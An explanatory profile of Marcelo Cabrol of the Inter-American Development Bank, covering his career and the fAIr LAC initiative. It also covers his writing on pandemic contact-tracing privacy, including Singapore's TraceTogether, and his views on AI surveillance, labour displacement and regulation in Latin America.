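# Marcelo Cabrol on AI, data and social policy in Latin America

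## Cabrol's career, posts and talks

Marcelo Cabrol is an Argentine development official who joined the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) in 1998 and later ran its Social Sector, the department that works on education, health, employment and welfare. From about 2020 he wrote and spoke, usually with colleagues, on how Latin American governments should use artificial intelligence (AI) and personal data in those services. He studied economics and political science as an undergraduate at the Universidad del Salvador, in Buenos Aires, and also has a master's in public policy from Georgetown University in Washington. His biographies list his Georgetown doctorate as "ABD" (all but dissertation).

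He spent his first years at the bank on social programmes and then advised its executive vice-president from 2005 to 2007, according to OECD's *Marcelo Cabrol, Chief, Education Unit, Inter-American Development Bank*. From 2007 to 2012 he was chief of the Education Division, where he promoted projects that brought new technology into schools and built partnerships with large corporations, according to Concordia's *Marcelo Cabrol*. He became manager of external relations in 2012, according to Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Marcelo Cabrol*. In that job he was in charge of all the bank's outside communications and started Demand Solutions, a programme that sought solutions from entrepreneurs to problems in public health, transport, energy and policing.

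In August 2017 he moved to the Social Sector, where his staff covered education, health, social protection, labour markets, gender and inclusion, according to AS/COA's *Marcelo Cabrol*. He left that post in October 2021. IDB's *Ferdinando Regalía* gives 16 October as his successor's start date, and The Org's *Marcelo Cabrol* lists him at IDB Lab from that month. He became chief of the Scalability, Knowledge and Impact division at IDB Lab, the bank group's arm for funding and testing new ventures. He still had that title in April 2025 but may not have it now. His division was one of three offices that prepared IDB Group's *2026 Impact Report* (2026), published in July, and he is not among the four people the report names as leaders of those offices.

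Cabrol's views carry weight mainly because he ran the Social Sector for four years. The department helps governments design their social policies, and ministers who took his advice on data were hearing it from a bank that also lends to their governments. His tenure covered the start of the bank's AI initiative and the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic. His career also gives some reason for caution, because he ran communications for five years and later joined a venture fund, so he has professional reasons to be hopeful about technology.

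### The bank and fAIr LAC

The IDB dates from 1959. The IDB (2023) says it provides long-term finance for economic and social development in Latin America and the Caribbean, carries out research, and gives governments and companies policy advice and technical help. The IDB Group also includes IDB Invest and IDB Lab. The Group reports that its projects helped 36 million people get health and nutrition services in 2024 and 2025, and that 68% of completed IDB projects achieved satisfactory development results, against a target of 75%.

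fAIr LAC is the group's initiative for responsible AI in the region ("LAC" stands for Latin America and the Caribbean). It began in late 2019, by the account of Carrasco, Rosales and Turiso (2023), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence as a Starting Point and Not as an Aspiration*. An early technical note sets out the plan. Its four authors, Cabrol, González and colleagues, in *fAIr LAC*, give the purpose as the responsible use of AI to improve social services and, eventually, to reduce inequality. The initiative would build a network of experts, train people in governments and firms, and run pilot projects, with new tools for judging whether a system was ethically acceptable. One worry in the note is unusually concrete. The authors did not want a future in which the poor get mass-produced technology and only the rich get personal attention.

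The initiative based its ethics on the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued in May 2019: inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Six countries of the region (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru) had already adopted them. Cabrol and colleagues judged that few had got far in applying them, so they proposed to concentrate on the difficulties agencies face when putting such principles into practice.

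The practical work was done partly through four hubs, in places where the IDB thought the initiative could become established and serve as a local reference. fAIr LAC's *Who we are* lists the hubs and their partners: the Mexican state of Jalisco, where partners include the university Tec de Monterrey and the non-profit C-Minds; Costa Rica, with the investment agency CINDE; Colombia, with C4IR, a centre for new technologies; and Uruguay, with the government's digital agency, AGESIC. Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Telefónica are both donors and expert advisers. This is awkward because fAIr LAC helps governments decide when to use AI, and some of its funders sell it, though the advisers also include Coding Rights, a Brazilian digital-rights group.

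In November 2023 the bank announced a second phase, fAIr LAC+. Jamaica Observer's *IDB launches expanded platform for responsible AI in LAC* (2023) reported it as a "one-stop-shop" of consulting, training and tools. The IDB named three areas of need: designing and applying regulation, adopting technology, and building skills. It promised pilots and "sandboxes", meaning supervised trials of new rules or systems, as well as programmes for startups and a network of AI research centres. The early note is about social services, Cabrol's department at the time, whereas the 2023 programme is about a country's whole AI economy and the rules for it. Work under the fAIr LAC name was still coming out two years later, when IDB Lab published *fAIr Tech Radar* (2025), a study of how far AI has spread in the region.

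### Model, bias and decision support

Cabrol and colleagues expect AI to help public employment services, among others, by matching people to vacancies and giving job seekers, employers and training centres better information.

Suppose such a service has ten years of records showing who applied for which job and who got it. An algorithm, which is a set of computing steps, searches those records for patterns, and the result of this training is a model. Given a new applicant's details, the model returns a prediction or a score, such as the chance that this person would be hired for a given post.

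Bias is a systematic error that disadvantages some groups, and it can come directly from the records used to train a model. Cabrol and colleagues cite a recruitment tool that Amazon tried in 2015. The company trained it on ten years of its own hiring, with each CV labelled 1 if the candidate had been accepted and 0 if not. Most people in the technology industry were men, so the tool learned that pattern and recommended a higher proportion of men. An employment service that trained a model on its own past placements could have the same problem.

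Bias can also arise when people are missing, or nearly missing, from the records. The note's example is face recognition. In a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, the error rate was 0.8% for white men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women, because lighter-skinned faces dominated the training data. In Latin American social services, the gap is more likely to be in poor rural areas, for which there is little or no data, according to the note. Informal work probably adds to the gap, because the IDB Group puts informal employment at about 55% and workers without contracts rarely appear in payroll databases.

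In decision support, an official uses the model's output but still makes the decision. In the employment service, a counsellor sees the score and chooses whom to put forward for interview. In the alternative, the system sends the invitations automatically. fAIr LAC covers both arrangements, which is sensible because a counsellor with a long queue and a few minutes per case may just follow the score.

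All of this concerns systems that classify and predict. Cabrol and colleagues wrote before chatbots built on large language models became available to the public, and they described every AI application of the time as "narrow", meaning good at only one task.

### The record in order of date

The list below runs from Cabrol's early blog posts to his 2025 talks. Undated posts are placed according to their subject or his job title.

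- About 2010 to 2012: short posts for the IDB education blog, written in Spanish and sometimes English. One, "¿Pastillas para curar la deserción escolar?", plays with the idea of a pill against dropping out of school. Another, "Talent is neither necessary nor sufficient for top quality education", starts from a book by David Shenk and from the fact that only 1% of the Latin American students who sat PISA, the international school test, reached the level of excellence. "Film and Education" recommends documentaries about American school lotteries and asks what the Latin American equivalent might be.
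- 12 April 2011: "Homework in class, the lesson at home", which appears in the blog archive IDB's *21st Century Skills*. Cabrol complains that teachers spend 80 to 90% of class time delivering one lesson to everybody, while pupils do their exercises at home with nobody to help. He suggests swapping the two.
- Undated, probably early 2010s: "El nuevo rock de América Latina y el Caribe", on the author page IDB's *Marcelo Cabrol*. After almost a decade of growth, he writes, the region will struggle to develop further without much more innovation.
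- 2014: *Escalando la nueva educación*, a collection of ten educational innovations and nine trends outside the state system. Rivas and Székely (2014), in *Escalando la nueva educación*, were the compilers, and Cabrol coordinated the project from the external relations office.
- 21 November 2014: "Inspirar y conectar", an article for the outlet Pulsosocial that the IDB reposted. He calls for a culture of innovation that makes use of technology.
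- Between August 2017 and October 2021: "Technology is Creating a Human-Centric Economy, and It's Based on Trust", a post on automation, skills and digital certificates. The byline reads Cabról, with a stray accent.
- About 2020: the fAIr LAC technical note, with Natalia González, Cristina Pombo and Roberto Sánchez, on the initiative's aims and the risks of AI in social services.
- 19 March 2020: a post on school closures by Cabrol (2020), in *Schools and coronavirus*. It opens with schools as a channel of contagion and with China's decision to postpone classes, in the version on the IDB blog.
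- 2020: an essay on privacy and the use of personal data in an epidemic.
- 2021: a book on what Cabrol and Sánchez call the intelligent digital welfare state, one that uses data and prediction to act before harm occurs.
- January 2025: the IDB Group's framework paper on AI and development, by Vargas, Muente Kunigami and colleagues (2025), with Cabrol among the contributors.
- 16 April 2025: a panel at Georgetown on AI in education, health care, agriculture, business and labour markets. The announcement is Georgetown Americas Institute's *Data for Humanity* (2025), and the other speakers came from the World Bank, Amazon Web Services and IBM.
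- 27 May 2025: a second Georgetown event. The 2025 talks bear on who gains from AI in the region and who should write its rules.

The list has no entry for 2026, and few of the posts that Cabrol signed alone are about AI. The post on trust is the clear exception, though AI is mostly the background to its argument about skills. One of the bank's blogs has an author page for him, under the IDB name, with no posts. His views on AI in government therefore appear mainly in co-authored work and talks.

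Cabrol's early posts show that his interest in technology came before his interest in AI. In 2011 he objected to giving strong and weak pupils the same lesson. About nine years later, the fAIr LAC note listed, among the promising uses of AI, courses that adapt to each pupil's progress, an approach that would address his objection. The note has four authors, so it is not certain that Cabrol wrote that line.

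### Whose view each source carries

That uncertainty affects most of the record. A signed post is the best evidence of what Cabrol thinks. In the post on trust, he writes in the first person about "what really keeps me up at night", and he was plainly happy to put his name to the enthusiasms in it. The bank's blogs also carry a notice, visible on the IDB education blog, that opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the bank's. But he signed as Social Sector manager, and a manager seldom publishes a view that would embarrass his employer. Agreement with bank policy in such a post is therefore weak evidence of his private convictions, though a departure from it would be stronger evidence.

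It is fair to say that Cabrol endorsed the arguments in his co-authored works, but unsafe to credit him with any particular sentence. The fAIr LAC note lists its authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The note also thanks an advisory group of 16 people, and its list of challenges came out of working sessions with specialists. Much of the text describes what the IDB intends to do. The note is therefore a statement of the bank's programme that Cabrol put his name to, and it is most natural to cite it as its authors' joint view.

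Talks are harder to use as sources. An announcement written beforehand, such as the one from the Georgetown Americas Institute, shows the topic the hosts chose and how they introduced him, but not what he said. A summary written afterwards is better, although the host has picked the points and often the words, and a phrase that sounds like a slogan may belong to whoever wrote the summary. Only a recording or a transcript can confirm that a phrase is Cabrol's own.

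The January 2025 framework, an institutional report, is good evidence of the IDB Group's position that year, but it is the weakest evidence of Cabrol's own and shows almost nothing about it. Vargas and colleagues led the framework and credit him by name as one of 25 team members. He may have drafted a chapter or commented on a page.

Biographies of Cabrol are useful for little beyond dates and job titles. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Marcelo Cabrol*, repeats almost word for word an earlier one from AS/COA, a New York forum on the Americas, including the claim that he is "consistently acknowledged for anticipating future trends". It lists him as an IDB Lab chief but also describes him as still managing the staff of the Social Sector, a job he left in 2021.

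## Using personal data in an epidemic

In the spring of 2020, many governments began using phones to find people who might have caught COVID-19. In *¿Es la privacidad de los datos el precio que debemos pagar?*, Cabrol and three co-authors asked whether the emergency justified looser privacy standards. The co-authors were Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, and Natalia González Alarcón and Cristina Pombo, who worked with Cabrol at the IDB. The English edition, *Is Data Privacy The Price We Must Pay to Survive a Pandemic?* (2020), is dated 14 April, less than four weeks after Singapore launched the app they praise most.

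The essay starts by assuming that data are a public good, meaning something that many can use at once and that nobody can be kept from using. Data meet only the first condition. Two agencies can use the same location record without depleting it, but a phone company can refuse to share it, and a strict privacy law may require the company to refuse. Much of the essay is in fact about who should be denied access to data.

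### Four designs

The authors use the World Health Organization's three steps for contact tracing. Health workers first find out whom a confirmed patient has been near, then record those contacts and get in touch with them, and finally follow up to test or warn them. Massachusetts was hiring more than 1,000 people to do this by interview, which the authors thought too slow. A phone can speed up the first step and detect strangers the patient couldn't name. It is much less useful when infected people have no symptoms and never take a test. The authors put the share of cases without symptoms at 18% to 42%.

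The designs they describe differ a good deal in how much a government learns:

| Place | Data | Who held the data | Whom the system could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | GPS traces of infected and quarantined people | The government | Patients, if officials published where they had been |
| Taiwan | Phone-mast records of people in quarantine | Phone networks, with alerts to the authorities | Anyone whose phone left the permitted area |
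| China (Alipay health code) | Location, travel, health and passport details | Unclear, though the police apparently had access | Every user, through a green, yellow or red code |
| Singapore (TraceTogether) | Bluetooth records of nearby phones, without location | Each user's own phone, by the essay's account | Infected users and the people they had met |

Removing names does not solve the problem in the South Korean design, because a handful of places and times can be enough to identify a patient. The authors give the example of "patient 31", whose movements became public. They also credit the country's success mainly to mass testing, with more than 350,000 tests by 25 March, so that success is weak evidence for GPS tracking. Taiwan's system, by contrast, monitored people who were already in quarantine and did not find new contacts.

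Cabrol and his colleagues worried most about China, where neither the company nor the government had explained how the system chose a colour. People could therefore receive an order to isolate without learning why. Cabrol's team feared a form of automated social control that would outlast the epidemic. People who never installed an app could also suffer if a relative's diagnosis became known. Some health workers had already had to move out because their neighbours were afraid of them.

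### The conditions and the false choice

Cabrol and his co-authors argue that each country needs technology that suits its circumstances, including its level of democracy and how far people trust the state. They say a country should consider what happens to members of a persecuted minority who take a test and disclose the result, and must not use health as a pretext for collecting information that could harm them. Places where many people lack a suitable phone, or work informally, need other solutions.

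The technical conditions are that governments should prefer tools that have already worked elsewhere and look harder at cryptography and differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can identify an individual. The paper says poor or inconsistent data are usually worse than none. On time limits, it mostly raises questions about when emergency powers end and what happens to the data afterwards. A footnote adds that exceptional measures in Europe must last no longer than the emergency.

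The list is sensible, but it sets no minimum uptake or deletion date and makes nobody responsible for switching off an app that fails. An IDB blog post from about the same time gives more exact legal requirements. The law should specify the purpose, the types of data, how long officials may keep them and who is responsible. Such detail mattered in a region where, according to AS/COA's *Latin America Hopes Big Data Can Beat the Virus*, privacy protection and enforcement were uneven.

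The authors conclude that the question in their title poses a false choice, because good technology lets a country fight a pandemic without giving up all its privacy. By saying "all", they concede that some privacy may be lost, though earlier they put privacy first and urged governments to use aggregated, anonymous data. Deutsche Telekom supplied data of this kind to Germany's public health agency. Such data can show which districts are busy, but it can't be used to warn a passenger that she sat beside an infected one. That warning requires a record of the individual encounter on somebody's device, so tracing always means giving up some privacy. The remaining questions are how much to give up, who holds the record and for how long.

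Immediately after putting privacy first, the authors ask whether it is already lost. They observe that most people install apps without reading the terms, and that the young in particular may not miss the privacy they have given up. They ask whether it could therefore be viable to relax data privacy temporarily in an emergency, but don't answer. The argument is poor, because accepting a games company's terms unread is not consent to a police search, and a games company can't order anyone to stay at home. The authors themselves cite a survey in which 51% of British respondents worried about the privacy of their data as the use of AI grew. Perhaps, to read them charitably, they were voicing a view common at the time. *The Ethical Imperatives of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) also calls the choice a false dichotomy, and criticises governments that presented invasive apps as a justified sacrifice.

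### What happened to Singapore's app

Cabrol and colleagues wrote that TraceTogether had succeeded because Singaporean society had committed to the app and adopted it quickly. As evidence, they cited 735,000 downloads in five days, or about 13% of the population.

An uptake of 13% is impressive for a launch, but it covers few encounters, because a Bluetooth app records an encounter only if both people have it. If a share *p* of the population uses the app and people mix at random, both people have it in *p* × *p* of encounters. With *p* at 0.13, that is 0.0169, or about one encounter in 60. Covering half of all encounters would take an uptake of about 71%. Random mixing is a rough assumption, since families and colleagues often install an app together, which raises coverage among them, while some people download it and never switch it on. Still, the app could hardly have recorded enough encounters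 to do its job by mid-April 2020.

Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge, told Parliament in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* that the programme had 4,923,054 users by 30 April 2021, about 92% of the population over the age of six. By the same calculation as before, that would cover about 85% of encounters. One reason for the high uptake was a small Bluetooth token for people without a smartphone, which addressed a concern in the essay. Singapore also tied the app and token to its check-in system for public places, which probably raised uptake more than civic commitment did.

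Infected people who had a device also had to agree to upload its records. From August 2021 to February 2022, about 93% of people with confirmed infections had a registered device, but only 52% of those with a device uploaded their data. Tracers therefore had device data for fewer than half of confirmed cases.

Automatic warnings went out about 18 hours after officials registered a case, compared with 28 hours when human tracers worked with the app's data. But the tracers were better at identifying people who were infected. Of the people the system warned automatically, 3.6% later tested positive, compared with 6.2% of those the tracers warned and 12.5% of those they quarantined. Because Bluetooth signals pass through walls, the automatic system counted only contacts that lasted at least 60 minutes without a break, so it must have missed many shorter ones. These figures don't measure how many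 infections the app prevented.

In May 2026 a member of parliament asked how many cases conventional tracing would have missed. The reply from Singapore's health ministry, *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing, Total Programme Cost* (2026), gives no figure because officials had deleted the detailed records. The ministry estimated that Singapore issued about 600,000 quarantine orders, with the TraceTogether app supplementing ordinary tracing, and believed that this had saved lives, but the estimate doesn't separate the app's contribution from the tracers'. The programme cost about 180 million Singapore dollars, most of it for tokens. By deleting the records, Singapore met one of the essay's conditions, the time limit, but made another, proof of effectiveness, harder to check. Officials could have met both by publishing fuller totals before they deleted the personal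 records.

The essay's account of the app's privacy has also held up poorly. The authors wrote that no central body received all the data, and they cited TraceTogether as an example of privacy by design, which means building a system to collect and expose as little data as possible. The app did leave out location, but the state held each user's registration details on a server. Balakrishnan explained that once the state deleted those details, nobody could decrypt the records that the user's device had exchanged with others. Until then, the server held what was needed to read those records. Infected users also sent their records to the government, which kept them.

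On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan (2021), the minister of state for home affairs, confirmed in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code. In a speech on the website of the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition member complained that several ministers had promised since at least mid-2020 that the data were for contact tracing only. According to the CSIS commentary *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, the power also covered BluePass, a tracing device for migrant workers. This is close to the danger described in the essay's discussion of minorities.

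Within days, the government admitted its error and promised to limit police use to seven categories of serious offence, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). Parliament passed the law that February. It required the data to be deleted once a minister decided the system was no longer needed for the epidemic, but set no date. The decision took effect after 5 January 2024, nearly four years after the launch. By 1 February, officials had deleted everything except data from a May 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

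Cabrol and colleagues had relied largely on the app's own description of what it collected. Code can limit what data a system gathers, but Singapore's police had the power under criminal law all along to demand the data it held. Cabrol and colleagues also argued that weak privacy erodes trust in the state. Only 1,155 users had asked to leave the programme by the end of April 2021, but this is weak evidence against that claim because leaving was inconvenient for anyone who used the app or token to check in.

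### IDB Lab's review of its own projects

IDB Lab applied similar conditions in 2020. It invited proposals in late March, received about 500 in ten days and found 20 eligible for grants of up to $150,000. *COVID-19 y el uso responsable de datos*, by Ramirez Rufino, Rosales Torres and colleagues, then assessed seven that relied on data. Cabrol did not co-write the paper, but it cites the 2020 essay and also calls the choice between privacy and health a false dilemma.

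They applied four tests:

- Technology: is it mature enough to do what the team proposes?
- Law: does the project comply with data-protection and medical rules?
- Operations: can the local health system act on the results?
- Epidemiology: does the idea make medical sense?

The working document behind the review is stricter than the essay. It requires teams to set the minimum uptake at which a system would work, and it rejects GPS for contact tracing because it produces too many false positives and false negatives. It also points out that an overwhelmed health service can't treat thousands of people just because an app flags them.

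The review changed at least one design. An Ecuadorian team had planned a contact-tracing app based on Asian models, with the government controlling the data. The reviewers steered it towards DP-3T, a European protocol that keeps encounter records on the phone and calculates the owner's risk there. The authorities would see only aggregate figures. The reviewers also told the team to drop a plan for Bluetooth beacons in shops and to report false positives and false negatives from a pilot.

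It is harder to judge how strict the review was, but it seems to have served more to advise projects than to screen them out. No project scored below "medium" on any test, and a Mexican antibody test got the top mark for epidemiology although its proposal gave no details of the data or samples it would use. IDB Lab was also assessing projects it had already chosen to support, with an outside consultant among the authors.

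Ramirez Rufino and colleagues give a better reason than the essay for calling the choice false. They argue that an app needs many users and people won't use one they distrust, so it can't succeed without privacy. They point to low uptake across Latin America as a sign of weak trust, although a lack of suitable phones could have had the same effect. They cite Germany's decentralised app as a good example, with about 12 million downloads by the end of June 2020. That is about one download for every seven Germans, which by the earlier calculation covers about 2% of encounters. Singapore got far higher uptake with a more centralised design and an entry system that pushed people to join. Privacy may help an app to spread, but on this evidence it is neither enough nor strictly necessary.

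### Cameras and company data

Cabrol returned to the subject a year later, in the 2021 book he wrote with Roberto Sánchez Ávalos. *¿Quién le teme a la inteligencia?* mainly makes the case for an intelligent digital welfare state, which would itself need a great deal of personal data, but one chapter is about surveillance. There they treat the pandemic as a Trojan horse for mass data collection that governments may not give up. They argue that China had never discarded a control measure when the reason for it passed, and that its surveillance became more permanent after the 2008 Olympics. They call it "highly risky" for governments to adopt a surveillance state on health grounds, even temporarily. This is a much firmer position than the open question of 2020, though a surveillance state is also more extreme than a temporary relaxation of privacy.

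They had also become less enthusiastic about Singapore. A note describes police entering homes without warning to check that people were in quarantine, and officers using security cameras and GPS to help locate more than 6,000 people.

The chapter gives companies as much attention as the state. It uses "metadata" broadly to mean the traces people leave when they search, buy things and move around. According to the chapter, five American technology firms hold more of this information than any public agency, and users hand it over through contracts they don't read. The 2020 essay treated that habit as a possible reason to relax privacy, but the book treats it as a second problem. A firm can sell the same data repeatedly, and a government that should regulate the trade may also want to use the data.

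Buenos Aires began using face recognition in 2019, before the pandemic, to find people wanted by the courts. The system included more than 7,000 cameras. That July it flagged Guillermo Ibarrola, and police held him for six days over a robbery in Bahía Blanca, a city he had never visited. The suspect was another man with the same name. The mistake appears to have been in the police record. If so, a more accurate camera would not have helped him, and the essay's warning about bad data applies. The United Nations' privacy expert, Joseph Cannataci, questioned whether such a system was proportionate for a list of 46,000 people, some of them wanted for minor offences.

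Other governments were buying similar equipment. Ecuador used a $240 million Chinese loan to expand its emergency service, with 4,300 cameras and 16 regional centres. Bolivia announced a system of 550 cameras, Asunción started with 50, and Mexico City bought more than 1,800 patrol cars with face and number-plate recognition. Cabrol and Sánchez Ávalos found that most of this had happened with little public knowledge and almost no opposition. One exception was São Paulo, where the justice system ordered a metro operator to stop filming passengers' reactions to advertisements because the practice violated their constitutional right to privacy.

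## Sharing the benefits and writing the region's own rules

Limits on personal data can protect people from harm, but they do not determine who benefits from AI. Cabrol gave an early answer to that question in his post on trust. For most of history, he writes, people did the work of machines, such as picking crops, sewing clothes and sorting data by hand. As machines take over these tasks, people become free to do work that depends on empathy and cooperation, which he expects to be safer and more rewarding. He admits that the change can be a disaster for someone who loses a job and can't find another.

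Cabrol wants governments to invest in teaching computer science, medicine, social science and business, and to combine courses with apprenticeships and jobs. His most specific proposal is a digital certificate, which a college would record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Workers could show the certificate to any employer, who could check it at once. Malta was already using one such system, Blockcerts, and the Bahamas planned to follow. He calls this a "quick win" for governments, because skilled migrants often have to start again when nobody can verify what they know.

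The certificate would help a nurse who moves from Venezuela to Peru. But it proves only that an institution issued a qualification, not that the training was good or that a job exists. Informal workers, who mostly learn by doing, have the fewest qualifications to record. The post reasonably presents the certificate as an administrative improvement, but given these limits and the lack of figures on hiring or pay, its case for the certificate as a response to automation is weak.

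### Displacement and retraining

Cabrol returned to the subject on 27 May 2025 in an online discussion with Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at Brookings and a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank. The announcement, Georgetown Americas Institute's *Beyond Displacement* (2025), listed both job losses and AI tools for retraining as topics, so the hosts had partly planned the contrast between the speakers. The institute's summary, *AI and the Future of Work in Latin America* (2025), quotes each man once and paraphrases the rest.

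Levy Yeyati expected AI to remove routine, middle-skill jobs in factories, call centres and offices. He worried about the speed of the change as much as the number of jobs lost. Informal work might shield some people for a while, but workers who lose their jobs often have no unemployment benefit or access to retraining. He also argued that AI replaces the function of a human worker, not just a particular task, so a new job is also at risk unless it differs in kind from the old one.

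This is a serious problem for the post on trust, which relies on people moving into work that machines can't do. By the hosts' account, Cabrol did not dispute that AI would displace workers, but he said it could also be used to teach each person at the right level and prepare people for jobs in digital services, renewable energy and health technology. He wanted public money for connectivity and training, because otherwise the gains would go to those who already had good schools and reliable internet. He most wanted to reach rural workers, women and young people. He complained that a lot of money was going into financial services for the rich and into commercial platforms, but that "there is less money going into what has an important public good component", such as health and education.

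Internet providers and colleges can turn away people who don't pay, so neither connectivity nor training is a public good in the economist's sense. Cabrol's case doesn't depend on the term, because poor households can't afford enough of either, and everyone benefits when more people are healthy and educated. Those are good reasons for a subsidy, but they don't establish how large it should be.

The two men agreed that the quality of a country's institutions would decide whether AI reduced or worsened inequality, that schools must teach both digital and social skills, and that tight budgets and political polarisation could get in the way. Levy Yeyati asked for stronger safety nets, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and statistics on the quality of new jobs as well as the number of lost ones. Cabrol wanted the IDB and similar bodies to help countries run pilots that they could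 later expand. If Levy Yeyati is right about speed, income support has to come before retraining, which takes months or years. The summary includes no proposal from Cabrol on income support, which is surprising because he used to run the bank's work on social protection, though the hosts may have left it out.

Neither speaker offered much evidence, at least in the summary. Levy Yeyati drew on his 2024 book, *Automatizados*, and Cabrol gave no figures for the investment gap. *Artificial Intelligence Framework for the Inter-American Development Bank Group* (Vargas, Muente Kunigami and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 40% of tasks are exposed to generative AI in 16% of jobs in Mexico, 11% in Peru and 27% in Chile. Exposure means that AI could do the task or help with it, so these figures are not forecasts of job losses.

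The framework gives better support to Cabrol's worry about access. It cites studies in which less skilled workers gained most from AI in customer service, software and professional writing, and another in which young, highly educated men used generative AI most. AI may therefore narrow the gaps among people who use it while leaving everyone else further behind. About 70% of households in Uruguay have a computer, whereas Honduras and El Salvador score below 14 out of 100 on the same measure. Along with public money, competition may improve access in cities. One study of mature telecoms markets in rich countries linked each additional competitor to prices about 8.6% lower. But competition won't do much for a village that no company wants to serve.

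### Three layers of rules

The last chapter of the 2021 book covers regulation. Cabrol and Sánchez Ávalos reject the idea that citizens should judge the risks of AI for themselves, comparing this to asking patients to analyse the chemicals in their medicine. They organise the chapter around three layers of governance (technical, ethical and legal) proposed by the researchers Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida.

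The technical layer consists of data and algorithms. Developers have to look for bias, explain individual predictions and leave a record that others can audit. Officials must first decide which groups to protect and what counts as fair treatment. If the law requires an agency to explain its decisions, the agency may have to use a simpler, less accurate model so that it can tell a family why it refused a benefit. Apple's credit card is an example of a system without explanations. In 2019 an engineer complained that it had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed their taxes jointly. Staff at Goldman Sachs, which assessed the applications, denied discriminating by sex but couldn't explain the result.

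The ethical layer covers what people may use AI for and how they should develop it. Cabrol and Sánchez Ávalos describe Google's 2017 contract to help the Pentagon recognise people and objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees objected, and in 2018 the company promised not to develop AI for weapons. The authors conclude that companies can correct themselves under pressure, but that self-regulation will never be enough. They list eight principles that a Harvard centre found in most codes of AI ethics, including privacy, accountability and human control. They think such codes can serve as a first draft of a law, but that nobody can punish a company that breaks one, and that some companies may sign for the publicity.

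The legal layer turns principles into enforceable duties. Cabrol and Sánchez Ávalos approach it through the history of road accidents. In 1896 a car travelling at about 6 km/h killed Bridget Driscoll in England, and a jury called the death accidental. The law of the time had developed around horses, and a driver was not always to blame if the animal bolted. Later law put the responsibility on the motorist, because a car has no will of its own. The two authors think driverless cars need rules closer to the old horse laws, since the software, like a horse, plays an active part in the accident.

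Their modern case is Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her six seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and the backup driver was watching a television show on her phone. The authors say that the algorithm can't be held responsible, but they leave open how to divide responsibility between the company and the programmer. They want companies to answer for the harm their products cause, and independent auditors to certify systems before sale.

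The chapter explains well why voluntary codes fail but says less about the law that should replace them. It names no regulator and sets no penalty or budget. It also raises the question of how to regulate without making projects unviable or removing the incentive to innovate. Cabrol made the same point at Georgetown in 2025, saying that too little oversight risks more inequality and exploitation, while too much could discourage innovation and investment. Few people would disagree, but the warning is of little use to a legislator until somebody says which rules are too much. The book's own proposal, certification before sale, could well be too much for a small firm.

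In *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a note for the IDB, Levy Yeyati (2025) has since suggested starting with registers of AI systems, clauses in public contracts and basic incident reporting. Certification and compulsory audits could come later, once governments have the staff. That would delay the book's main safeguard, but a certificate is of little use if nobody is competent to check it.

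### How far Cabrol argues for regional rules

In the epilogue, Cabrol and Sánchez Ávalos write that an intelligent digital welfare state must rest on Latin America's cultural, social and political particularities. They say the region can lead discussions about the ethics and justice of AI, because these discussions let its societies examine prejudices they have applied for years. They say governments, companies, universities and civil society should all take part, and point to international forums where this already happens. Earlier in the book, they call standards and limits crucial for the region to get a fair share of the benefits.

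The authors argue for taking part and adapting, not for legal independence or rejecting foreign rules. They draw on a Harvard review of principles and on British and American legal history, and they want companies to meet international standards of risk management. According to the Georgetown summary, Cabrol spoke in 2025 of balance and of the IDB as a source of money and technical help. The summary doesn't record him saying that Latin America should write its own rules.

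Two others make stronger statements than Cabrol. In the book's prologue, Iván Duque, then president of Colombia, calls for legal and above all ethical frameworks adapted to the region, and he expects each country to develop its own version of the digital welfare state. In his 2025 note, Levy Yeyati explicitly advises against simply importing models designed elsewhere.

### Local rules and borrowed ones

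The best argument for local rules is that foreign ones assume institutions that many Latin American countries lack. The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on riskier systems. To apply it, a government must know which systems its agencies use and what data those systems rely on. According to Levy Yeyati, 83% of countries in the region have no inventory of government data, and 70% have no public body in charge of data policy, so a copied law would go largely unenforced. Inequality is another reason for local rules, because a biased system does more damage where access to credit, courts and public services is already very unequal. A model that works well on European records may also fail on the region's many informal workers.

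But a shortage of regulators is also a reason to rely on other countries' work. In a joint index by the OECD and the IDB, the region scores 9% on monitoring digital government, compared with 44% for OECD countries. A small state that can't staff an AI agency could accept another country's test results and spend its money on handling complaints and carrying out inspections. Separate national rules would also divide a market of 650 million people, and large foreign suppliers could afford the extra lawyers more easily than local start-ups. Exporters have to meet European or American requirements anyway.

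Dependence on foreign suppliers limits what a small country can demand, but it also makes joint demands more valuable. This dependence extends even to the IDB Group's framework, which states that its text was edited with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all made by American companies.

Governments can reasonably use technical standards and testing methods developed elsewhere, because these work in many countries. Test data, the choice of groups to protect and the route for appeals have to be local. Projects of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) combine shared and local elements. In one, according to an IDB project document, the Spanish industry association Adigital contributes expertise to a programme on tools and certification for responsible AI. In another, the OECD is leading work on a policy toolkit with resources specific to the region. The IDB's *Regional Dialogue on AI Policies in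 Latin America and the Caribbean* gives the programme of a workshop on the toolkit in Costa Rica.

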